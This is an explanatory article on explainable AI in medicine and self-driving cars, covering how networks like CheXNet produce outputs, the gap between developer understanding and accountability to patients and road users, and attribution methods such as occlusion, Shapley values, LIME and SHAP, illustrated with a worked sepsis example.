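# Explainable AI: developer understanding and accountability in medicine and self-driving cars

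## Neural networks and the black-box problem

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a computer system produced a given output. The system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Developers want explanations so that they can understand and repair their systems, while the people responsible for a decision or affected by it want to know why it was made. Much of the debate over whether such systems need explanations, and what the explanations are good for, concerns medicine and driving, where a wrong output can kill someone.

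### From an X-ray to a probability

CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from Stanford University, is a convenient example because its makers published the design. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network of 121 layers that takes in a frontal chest X-ray and outputs a single number between 0 and 1, the probability that the X-ray shows pneumonia. The network is small and old by current standards, but newer ones use the same arithmetic.

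The X-ray enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each of them a number for brightness. A layer consists of many small calculating units. In outline, each unit takes some of the numbers from earlier layers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and a is the unit's activation, the number it outputs for this image. The weights stay the same from patient to patient, while the activations change. In the first layers, each unit covers only a small patch of pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so an edge or a bright spot produces a high activation wherever it lies. Later layers combine these activations to respond to larger and more complicated patterns. At the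 end, 1,024 activations remain. The network multiplies each by one last weight, adds everything into a score z, and converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12.

Nobody types in the weights. Rajpurkar and colleagues began with the weights of a network that had already learned to sort everyday photographs, then adjusted them on 98,637 X-rays. Each X-ray carried a label, pneumonia or no pneumonia, which software had extracted from the radiologist's written report. The adjusting needs a measure of error, called the loss. For an X-ray with the pneumonia label the loss is −w₊ log p, and for one without it the loss is −w₋ log(1 − p). The factor w₊ is the share of negative images in the training set and w₋ is the share of positive ones, which keeps the few pneumonia cases from drowning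 among the many others. Suppose one image in a hundred is positive. A pneumonia case to which the network gives a probability of 0.9 then costs about 0.10, and one to which it gives 0.1 costs about 2.28. (The weighting also means that the output is not a literal frequency. An image with no information in it either way would ideally get 0.5, although only one patient in a hundred had the disease.)

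Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The computer runs 16 images through the network, calculates the loss, uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to lower that loss, and adjusts every weight slightly. Whenever the loss on a separate set of 6,351 images stopped falling, the team made these adjustments ten times smaller, and it kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on that set. The team then compared the network, CheXNet, with four radiologists on 420 other X-rays. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of cases that were caught. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best of the four scored 0.442.

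A doctor can't learn from this public information why CheXNet gave a particular patient a score of 0.88. The network has roughly seven million weights and performs nearly three billion multiplications per image. A computer could print them all, and the printout would be a complete and accurate record of how the score was calculated. But a single weight doesn't represent anything in particular. It is used in the calculation for every patient, and changing it alone usually makes almost no difference. Even the last step, a weighted sum, combines 1,024 unlabeled activations. The doctor wants to know whether the score came from a cloudy patch in the left lung or from a mark left on the image by a portable scanner, but both would appear in the printout as long columns of decimals. With an ordinary program, one could ask the programmer what a line was for. CheXNet's programmers chose the layers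 and the loss, but the training procedure set the weights.

### Secret or unintelligible

Engineers call a device a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. In AI, the term covers two problems. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, makes much the same distinction between models whose workings are known but too complex to interpret and models whose workings are inaccessible to the observer.

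CheXNet is unintelligible but not secret. The opposite seems true of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner does not disclose the formula, but Rudin cites evidence that it is not complicated. Rudin also reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well.

Hospitals encounter both problems, sometimes in successive versions of one product. The records company Epic supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 was a penalized regression, a weighted sum with fixed coefficients. Anyone who had the coefficients could work out by hand how much each item in a patient's record added to the score. Version 2, released in November 2022,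 adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so having its parameters would help a human reader much less. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that this version is in use at hundreds of US hospitals. Its evaluation of 227,091 hospital stays found good overall discrimination but wide variation between institutions and many false alarms. Outsiders can evaluate either kind of black box this way, by comparing its outputs with what happened to the patients.

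Secrecy and unintelligibility have different remedies, however. A court, a regulator or a customer with a strong contract can end secrecy by forcing disclosure, but disclosing a model does little to explain it if its own makers cannot understand it. Rudin adds that outsiders can at least see which variables an open but complicated model uses, whereas they may not even be able to run a secret one on test cases. The two problems also reinforce each other. A rival can easily reconstruct a very simple formula from its outputs, so a vendor that wants to protect its product has a reason to make it complicated. Research on explainable AI deals mostly with unintelligibility, and an unqualified "black box" in that literature usually means a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasons nobody, including its makers, can understand.

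### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

Mittelstadt says the field has no broadly agreed definitions of "interpretability", "transparency", "explanation" or "explainability", and the major authors do define these terms differently.

Rudin uses "interpretable" and "explainable" for opposite practices. She calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that people can follow it, as with a short list of rules or a points system like those doctors already use. Explainable machine learning, by contrast, leaves the black box as it is and builds a second model to explain it. Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for both, and distinguishes intrinsic interpretability, which comes from restricting the model's design, from post hoc interpretability, which comes from analysing the model after training. The American defence research agency DARPA used "explainable" as the broader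 term and listed interpretable models as one way to achieve explainability. A points system may therefore be classed as explainable AI in one paper and as an alternative to it in another.

A model is interpretable by design if its decision passes through steps that a person can read. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained model. CheXNet offers only a post hoc explanation, a heat map over the X-ray.

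The word "explanation" is also ambiguous. Many papers use it to mean a simplified copy of a black box, such as a small decision tree fitted to a large network's outputs. Rudin prefers to call such copies summaries of predictions, because a copy can match the outputs while using quite different variables. Mittelstadt treats them as tools for deriving explanatory statements. In the everyday sense, which suits doctors and drivers better, an explanation answers a person's question about why a system produced an output.

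### From MYCIN to deep networks

Early AI systems gave such answers fairly easily. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise on severe bacterial infections, held its medical knowledge as several hundred rules obtained from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is Neisseria.

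During a consultation, the doctor could type WHY in reply to MYCIN's questions. In one recorded session, the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and WHY displayed the rule then in use. The organism was already known to be a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, so if the infection came from outside the hospital, the organism probably belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY displayed the purpose of that rule, which was to identify the organism. The command HOW displayed the evidence for a conclusion. For the gram stain, that evidence was the doctor's own answer to question 11.

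According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's own retrospective, the feature began as a debugging aid when Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then saw that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. The chapter also says that physicians must understand a consultant's advice before they act on it, because they are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of what they do.

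MYCIN's displays accurately showed the rules it had applied but did not explain why those rules were sound. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. No one learned how much the displays would have helped on a ward, either. *Major Lessons from This Work* records that the team never carried out its planned hospital trial and retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, despite studies showing that MYCIN made excellent decisions.

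WHY and HOW were possible because doctors had supplied the terms in every rule, such as "gram stain." Machine learning removed that advantage, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained networks. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues and credits DARPA with popularizing it.

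DARPA planned its programme in 2015, started the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021, as Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) recount. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. This asks for more than MYCIN gave, because a rule on a screen says little about where the program is weak. The definition also has a particular person in mind, the end user who depends on the system's output, such as an intelligence analyst or the operator of an autonomous vehicle. Eleven teams worked on techniques and a twelfth on the psychology of explanation. The techniques fell under three strategies:

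- deep explanation, which alters a deep network so that it learns features people can recognise or generates explanations alongside its outputs
- interpretable models, which have a more structured or causal form from the start
- model induction, which experiments on a finished black box and infers an approximate, readable model from its responses

Methods for explaining deep networks multiplied in the same years. Many score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Later work tries to establish what the network's internal activations represent. This amounts to recovering the kind of vocabulary that experts provided by hand for MYCIN.

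### The clinical decision aid and the self-driving car

A clinical decision aid is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a patient. CheXNet would be one if a hospital used it, and Epic's sepsis alert already is one. The defining feature is that a clinician decides whether to act on the output, and can ignore it, order another test or ask a colleague. The clinician also tends to have information that the software lacks. CheXNet used a single frontal image and no patient history, and Rajpurkar and colleagues note that up to 15 per cent of accurate diagnoses require a side view. A radiologist who has the side view and the history must decide how far to adjust the network's 0.88. Rudin argues that a black box makes this very difficult, because the user cannot tell what information the number already reflects.

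In a self-driving car, the output becomes motion within a fraction of a second. Engineers usually divide the job into perception, planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras, and often from radar and laser scanners, into a description of the surroundings, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead moving left at a certain speed. Planning uses that description and a forecast of what others on the road will do to choose the car's path over the next few seconds. Control converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking, and corrects small errors many times a second.

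A modular design separates perception from planning, and engineers can read what passes between them. If the car fails to brake for a cyclist, they can check whether the cyclist was missing from perception's list of objects or was listed but the planner still chose a bad path. The components may be neural networks, in which case this check can show which one failed but not why. An end-to-end design trains one network to go from sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and braking. Such a network need not contain a list of objects, although some developers train it to produce one as an extra output. End-to-end training can improve the whole chain at once, and the choice of path isn't limited to the information engineers chose to include in perception's output.

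A system's share of the driving is separate from how its makers built it. With driver assistance, the car may steer and keep its speed, but a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that duty. Between the two are systems that let the driver look away until the car signals them to take over. A driver using assistance has the authority to overrule the machine, as a clinician does, but perhaps only a second or two to use it. A passenger in a driverless car has no such role, so an explanation of the car's behaviour is more likely to help the engineers who test it beforehand or the investigators who reconstruct a crash.

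## Understanding for developers and accountability to others

After a driverless car injures a cyclist, the engineers who test the car may study its recordings to make the next version drive better. A court hearing the cyclist's claim may use the same recordings to decide who should have prevented the crash and what they owe the cyclist. Research on explainable AI serves both purposes, often without distinguishing between them.

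Developer understanding is knowing how a model works well enough to predict its behaviour, debug it and improve it. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain a decision to others who may judge it and impose consequences.

| | Developer understanding | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Engineers and researchers who build, test or repair the model | Patients, road users, regulators, courts and others entitled to judge the decision |
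| What they ask | What has the model learned, and on which inputs does it fail? | Why did this happen to this person, and was it acceptable? |
| When | Mostly during training and testing | Mostly after a decision, though regulators ask before release |
| What counts as success | Predictions about the model come true and repairs work | The people asking can check the answer and judge the decision by it |
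| What they do with the answer | Change the data, the design or the training | Accept the decision, contest it, claim compensation or restrict the system |

Doctors don't fit neatly into either group. A radiologist who gets a score of 0.88 from CheXNet wants to know right away whether to act on it. If she does, she becomes the one who owes the patient an explanation.

### What accountability requires

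Much of the literature on AI accountability takes its definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, whom *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) quotes as calling it "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator or a hospital's review board. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds that anyone harmed by blameworthy action is almost always part of the forum too, and so may demand an explanation.

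*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) sets three conditions for accountability: the forum can request information from the agent, discuss it with the agent, and sanction the agent. Only people and organisations can be fined or lose a licence, so they have to give the account, even though current language models answer questions about their own outputs in a way that may resemble the start of such a discussion.

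Transparency and traceability are easy to confuse with accountability. Transparency means making information available. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* contrasts its attitude, "see for yourself how it works", with the more active "let me tell you how it works, and why". A company that publishes its code is transparent, but it may still refuse to answer questions about it. Traceability means being able to follow an output back to what produced it, such as the software version, the sensor data and the activations inside the network. A forum can use a good log to check an account, but having a log does not oblige anyone to give one.

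Justification means giving good reasons for a decision. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) points out that people who make high-stakes decisions have to justify them to others whether or not software was involved. Many of the reasons lie outside the model, such as how common a disease is or the patient's history. A doctor can therefore justify a treatment without knowing how a model came to recommend it. Even a perfect explanation of the model might show that the recommendation was unjustified.

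*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats legal liability as the part of accountability that concerns legal responsibility and sanctions. A review board can question a surgeon and change a hospital's procedures without anyone being liable. In some areas of law, a company must pay for harm even if it was not at fault, so the injured person may get compensation but no explanation.

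*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) considers a public office that uses software built around its designer's own priorities. If citizens can demand an answer from the office but not from the designer, accountability is only formal. A hospital would be in the same position if its doctors had to answer for software that only the vendor could explain.

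### Who wants an explanation

In 2018, Preece, Harborne and colleagues, in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, argued that researchers disagree about what "explainable" means because they belong to different communities. They described four:

- developers, who build applications and want explanations for testing and debugging
- theorists, who want to understand neural networks and advance the science
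- ethicists, a broad group including lawyers, journalists and policy-makers, who want fairness, accountability and transparency
- users, who need to decide whether to act on an output or to justify having done so

Preece and colleagues connect these groups to the software engineering distinction between verification (checking that engineers built the system right) and validation (checking that they built the right system). Developers and theorists focus more on verification, so they tend to prefer explanations based on a model's internal workings. Users and ethicists care more about what the system does, and comparisons with familiar examples often suit them better. Preece and colleagues admit that this may overgeneralise. They also trace the division back to the expert systems of MYCIN's generation. Developers often found those programs' printed reasoning hard to interpret, and subject specialists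 did not recognise it as similar to their own.

They propose a single explanation with three layers. Their example is a wildlife camera that labels an animal as a gorilla. The bottom layer, traceability, is a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the image that contributed most to the label. The middle layer, justification, names those parts as features of a gorilla. The top layer, assurance, uses test images to show that the system does not label humans as gorillas. The layers are useful to several audiences, but none of them records who chose the training photographs or who decided that the tests were sufficient.

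The category of "users" is also very wide. In an insurance example, Preece and colleagues include the employee who operates the software, the company's director and the client whose policy it prices. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) separate such people in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, which concentrates on stakeholders outside the development team and lists eight classes: prediction-recipients, end users, expert users, regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. A hospital patient is a prediction-recipient, because the software's output reaches the patient through a clinician. The clinician is an expert user, and someone driving a car with automated features is an end user.

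McDermid and colleagues also give six purposes for an explanation. These are clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in an output, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. Their examples show how much the timing varies:

| Person asking | Situation | Purposes | When they need the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before release |
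| Service provider | Putting it into service | Confidence, compliance, sometimes improvement | Before release |
| Expert user | Using its advice | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the output |
| End user | Using the service | Consent and control, challenge | With the output |
| Prediction-recipient | Affected by the advice | Challenge | With the output, and possibly later for legal proceedings |
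| Accident investigator | Examining an incident | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After the incident |

The team based these categories on its experience with developers, industry and regulators, and calls for further studies to test them. It doubts that explanations given during a journey would be much use to drivers. The table also shows that people in one role can want explanations for more than one purpose. An accident investigator, for example, wants both to establish whether a company followed the rules and to improve the next system. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about developers, who may act as validators when they audit a model.

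### The human decisions behind a model

McDermid and colleagues argue that no explanation of a model can fully account for a decision. Explanation methods may describe how a certain measurement had a large influence on an output, but somebody can always ask why it should have. The model gives the measurement weight because this produced accurate results during training. That accuracy depended on the training data and on a measure of error, and people chose both. The justification therefore has to come from the developers, who must explain why they used those data, why they preferred some errors to others, and why they thought the system was ready.

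For a self-driving car, one such decision is how readily the car should treat a shape as a pedestrian. A life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus may cause a false alarm. Developers may accept many false alarms to miss fewer real people, and the network's weights will reflect that choice but not the reason for it. Developers may also have to show that their training data covered every sort of road junction in the country where the car will drive.

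Explanation methods can reveal differences between models with similar accuracy. McDermid and colleagues describe two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The team trained both on 1,839 admissions and tested them on 231, with almost identical accuracy of 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. The team then used DeepLIFT, which scores each input by its contribution to the output. Age, gender and ethnicity had scores near zero in the first network, while the second relied more on age and gender. The first also gave more weight to the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode, which clinicians would normally consider.

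A developer could use this result to choose between the networks, and a regulator could use it to question the choice. But it doesn't settle whether a model should use a patient's age, so someone has to decide that and defend the decision. McDermid and colleagues warn that hiding characteristics such as gender from a model rarely removes the risk of bias and can make it worse.

Engineers on a large project may make most decisions without conscious thought, such as when they inherit a dataset or keep a default setting. A court or regulator can still judge the answer "nobody thought about it." A more serious limitation is that good records of human decisions can't replace knowledge of the model. A company may be able to show that it chose its data carefully and tested the car thoroughly, yet not know why the car braked on an empty road.

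### The argument for putting developers first

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that research has suffered from mixing the two motivations. They use the names RED XAI for explanations that help experts research, explore and debug models, and BLUE XAI for explanations that serve responsibility, legal requirements, trust and ethics. Their argument for giving more attention to the experts runs roughly as follows:

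1. AI models often have faults, and making them safe requires someone to find and fix these.
2. The people who can do this are developers and other technical experts, who need explanations that are faithful to the model, even if they are complicated.
3. Many other people can't use such explanations or don't want them. Even SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for scoring inputs, may be very difficult to understand without technical knowledge.
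4. Judging every method by the needs of lay users holds back tools for experts. Reviewers often ask for user studies, even of methods whose results no end user will see, and this makes advanced techniques harder to publish.
5. Research for experts is neglected. Most of the highly cited reviews that Biecek and Samek examined concentrate on trust, fairness and users' rights, and few concentrate on debugging.

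They conclude that researchers should develop many more methods for questioning models, and needn't wait until the problems of explaining models to the public are solved. One of their examples is a model that estimates the risk of dying from COVID-19, which officials might use to decide who gets a vaccine first. A patient would want to know why the model gave a particular estimate. A researcher could instead train several types of model on the same data and compare how their estimates change with age and existing illness. Few patients would ask for this comparison, but it is valuable. If models predict equally well but their estimates change differently with age, the data alone do not settle how the risk depends on age.

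The point about user studies is convincing, because it makes little sense to ask patients to rate a debugging tool. The claim of neglect is much weaker, since a handful of review articles is poor evidence of what researchers and companies do. Biecek and Samek themselves suggest that companies may keep their best debugging methods secret, which would make this work look rarer than it is. Research on the internal mechanisms of networks has also grown, and Dhar and colleagues list developers as the only suitable audience for two of its main techniques, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders.

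Jessica Newman had already argued on behalf of users and affected people in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. She argued that engineers' goals come first in practice and that outsiders get little insight into systems that affect their lives. Engineers who discover a flaw may have little incentive to tell anyone outside the company. She also compared how engineers, people deploying AI and policy-makers describe the aims of explanation, and found that only the policy-makers considered the effects on wider communities.

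Developers can only repair faults they recognise, and other people may be better placed to spot them. A patient may know that a diagnosis in her record is wrong. Cyclists may object to how closely a car passes them, even if the distance meets the company's standard. People can't raise these objections effectively unless they know what the system did. Improving the next version also doesn't help those whom the current one has already harmed.

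Biecek and Samek could reply that they call the two kinds of explanation complementary and don't propose denying anyone an answer. This seems right, and it suggests that where researchers should put their effort is a separate question from what organisations owe to people. Much of what a patient might reasonably ask, such as who tested the system and how often it fails for people like her, requires disclosure rather than a new explanation method. One can therefore accept most of the argument about research and still insist on a duty to answer. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) uses the RED and BLUE scheme in this way, assigning detailed technical explanations to developers and auditors and simpler ones to members of the public who may want to contest a decision.

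The argument is weaker where the obstacle is technical. If nobody can produce an explanation of an individual output that is both accurate and understandable to a patient, more disclosure will not provide one, and better debugging tools might not either.

### Four cases

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an interview with a company that had trained a model to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers. The company found that the model relied on the mouth, which was a good enough clue because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer can use this finding to look for training videos in which the two movements occur separately. If a clinic used similar software to measure how well patients with facial paralysis can raise their cheeks, a patient could not learn from the same finding whether his own score was wrong or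 what the clinic would do about it.

An explanation can also help the person affected by a decision when it gives developers nothing to fix. Bhatt and colleagues describe counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have been granted a loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Another organisation in their study hoped to use the method to show people applying for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, how to correct errors in their applications. An applicant who learns that a mistyped date caused a problem has a true reason and can act on it, even though the model may be working as intended. The loan applicant may still ask why the bank gives income so much weight, and the bank has to answer her.

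When a simple model is kept secret, its developers understand it completely, but the person it affects doesn't understand it at all. The COMPAS tool used in American courts may be such a model, if the evidence cited by Rudin is right. Newman notes that the court in *Loomis v. Wisconsin* did not treat a criminal risk algorithm's lack of explainability as a violation of due process. A defendant assessed by a secret but simple model needs disclosure rather than a better explanation method. The vendor could instead show the formula to a regulator in confidence, which would make the vendor accountable to the regulator but leave the defendant to rely on the regulator's judgement.

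Finally, suppose a hospital develops a short points score for sepsis using only the records of patients under sixty, because these were the easiest to obtain, and then applies it to everyone. Its developers can predict every output, and anyone can read the score. The fault lies in the choice of records, made before training, and understanding the arithmetic would not excuse it. Preece and colleagues would call this an "unknown known", something outside the system's scope that people elsewhere know perfectly well. A similar real case is the algorithm that assigned exam grades to students in England. According to Brookings, it was simple, and it favoured rich schools by giving weight to each school's past performance. Students learned how it worked and still protested in cities around the country, because they wanted a different decision.

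### Who uses explanations in practice

The best-known early evidence on who uses explanations comes from Bhatt and colleagues, who interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them hoped the tools would help with debugging. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organisations, described what they had tried. Machine-learning engineers were the main users of explanations, which served as sanity checks before they released a model. The most common type of explanation scored the importance of each input. Organisations rarely showed explanations to the people affected by a decision.

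The interviews suggest several reasons for this. Explanations often disagreed with experts, sometimes because the model had learned a misleading correlation, so organisations wanted a person to check them first. Some methods were too slow, and some might reveal private information. One insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced the price of their policy. The calculation took too long, and when the company let it run, it kept finding the same drivers, who influenced everyone's price but were unlike other customers. Many organisations also had no clear idea why they wanted explanations.

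Engineers at the company with the cheek-raise detector also had difficulties. They could inspect heat maps for one video but found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames. The results can't show how common any practice was across industry, because most of the organisations that had tried explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association, and the group included academics and civil-society bodies.

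*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of interview and survey research, finds that the use of interpretability toolkits has grown since 2023. Practitioners increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter most to their stakeholders. This is a move away from explanations made only for engineers, although stakeholders may not receive the adapted explanations or find them useful. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) named judging the quality of explanations as a key challenge.

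Some researchers and practitioners use only interpretable models, which people can read, so they do not have to check whether a separate explanation matches the model. In a survey reported in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), nine of 43 researchers and practitioners did this, and another nine combined interpretable models with post hoc explanations. A survey this small is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

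In medicine, much of the evidence comes from interviews. Dutch clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) worried about taking responsibility for decisions even when they trusted the AI enough. The study also suggests that clinicians can find importance scores too simple to believe, although researchers often praise the scores for their simplicity.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) compared eight clinicians with eight AI experts in the Netherlands by reanalysing interviews from 2024 on what information clinicians need about AI tools. The experts emphasised performance measures and technical settings. The clinicians cared more about how to interpret an output and act on it, including when the tool applied and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. One clinician said doctors would not be able to understand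 everything about a model and would not need to.

Some clinicians produced their own kind of explanation by changing the inputs and watching the output. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually vigorous 80-year-old, to see how a fitter patient might respond to a treatment. This shows how the model uses age, but the prediction may not suit the patient, because a vigorous 80-year-old is not necessarily like a typical 70-year-old. Mingels and colleagues call such experiments "tinkering" and note that they are not formal validation.

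Most of the clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess an AI system independently. They relied on developers, expert review boards and internal regulators to do it, although they would still have to answer for the clinical decision themselves. One clinician wanted clearer guidelines for testing AI before relying on it, like the phased trials required for new medicines. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, all from specialist centres, and the interviewer had not set out to ask about responsibility. The findings are therefore better evidence of what concerns some clinicians than of how many share the concern.

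## Marking which parts of an input mattered

The most common explanations in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews were importance scores, also called attributions. An attribution method takes a trained model f and one input x with features x₁ to x_d, and gives each feature a score φᵢ for its contribution to the output. The features may be pixels, words or entries in a patient's record. A positive score usually means the feature raised the output, and a negative score usually means the feature lowered it. When the input is an image, the scores can be shown as colours over it to form a saliency map.

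An invented example shows why there is more than one way to calculate these scores. Suppose a model estimates the risk of sepsis from two signs, fever and a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. It gives these risks:

| | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Fever | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A patient with both fever and high lactate has a risk of 0.80, 0.70 more than a patient with neither. Fever alone adds 0.10 and high lactate alone adds 0.20. The remaining 0.40 appears only when the two occur together, and the table doesn't show which sign to attribute it to.

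### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method. It replaces a part p of the input with something neutral, runs the model again and records the drop:

φ_p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

Without the fever, the patient's risk falls from 0.80 to 0.30, so fever scores 0.50. Without the high lactate, it falls to 0.20, so lactate scores 0.60. The scores add up to 1.10, although the risk rose by only 0.70, because each includes the 0.40 that occurs only when both signs are present. Occlusion can also give too little credit. If either sign alone produced a risk of 0.80, removing just one would change nothing, and both would score zero.

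With images, occlusion covers one patch at a time. Kim and Joe (2022), in *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars*, tried this on small pictures of vehicles and road signs. They worried that a network might label a picture "straight road" because of the blue sky at the top. They divided each picture into 64 squares, blacked out one square at a time, and measured how far the activations in the last hidden layer moved from their original values. Squares that moved the activations further received a stronger purple tint. But a distance is never negative, so the tint doesn't show whether a square supported the label or counted against it.

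A black square is also unusual in a photograph, so the output may change because the network's training data included no such pictures, rather than because the covered part was important.

### Shapley values, LIME and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 solution to the game theory problem of dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The calculation adds the patient's signs one at a time, starting from a patient with neither. If fever comes first, it adds 0.10 and lactate then adds 0.60. If lactate comes first, it adds 0.20 and fever then adds 0.50. Averaging the two orders gives fever (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30 and lactate (0.20 + 0.60)/2 = 0.40. These add up to 0.70, and each sign gets half of the shared 0.40.

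With d features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features. The second is how much the output changes when feature i is added to S. Occlusion uses only the term in which S contains every other feature.

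Shapley proved that only his rule has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the result gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each. The scores are hard to calculate because twenty features already have more than a million combinations, and a chest X-ray has about 50,000 pixels.

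LIME, a method from 2016, approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum. It makes many copies of the input with some parts switched off, runs the model on each, and fits the sum g(z) = φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ to the outputs, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if not. The fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and the penalty Ω(g) keeps the number of terms small. The coefficients φᵢ are the scores.

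The sepsis patient has only four possible copies, so we can leave out the penalty. The original gets a weight of 1, each copy with one sign missing gets 0.5, and the copy with neither sign gets 0.2. The best fit is then −0.10 + 0.38 for fever + 0.48 for lactate. This gives 0.76 for this patient, close to the true 0.80, but it gives a patient with neither sign an impossible risk of −0.10. The scores also depend on how "near" is defined, because different weights would produce different scores.

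*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a framework that groups six existing methods, including LIME, into one class and proposes Shapley values as their common measure. One version, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of sum as LIME but requires it to match the model's output exactly for the full input and for the input with everything removed. When the combinations with only some parts removed are weighted in a particular way, the sum's coefficients are the Shapley values. Developers usually run the model on only a sample of these combinations, so the result is an estimate. For models built from decision trees, such as version 2 of Epic's sepsis alert, TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly.

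An exact Shapley value can still mislead someone who uses it to predict the model's output. The sum for the sepsis patient is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40, so a nurse might expect a patient with fever alone to have a risk of 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, but the model gives 0.20. No simple sum can reproduce all four numbers in the table, because the effect of each sign depends on whether the other is present.

### Choosing a baseline

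These Shapley values compare the patient with a baseline, here someone who has neither sign. Changing the baseline changes the scores, even for the same model and patient. On a ward where every patient has a fever, a doctor might ask why this patient has a higher risk than the others. The baseline is then a patient with fever and normal lactate, whose risk is 0.20. Both patients have a fever, so fever scores zero and lactate gets the whole difference of 0.60.

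Another option is to average the scores over several baselines. If half of the comparison patients have neither sign and half have only fever, averaging the scores from the two baselines gives 0.15 and 0.50.

| Method | Fever | High lactate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one sign at a time | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| LIME with the weights above | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Shapley, compared with neither sign | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
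| Shapley, compared with fever only | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapley, compared with high lactate only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shapley, compared with an even mix of neither and fever only | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

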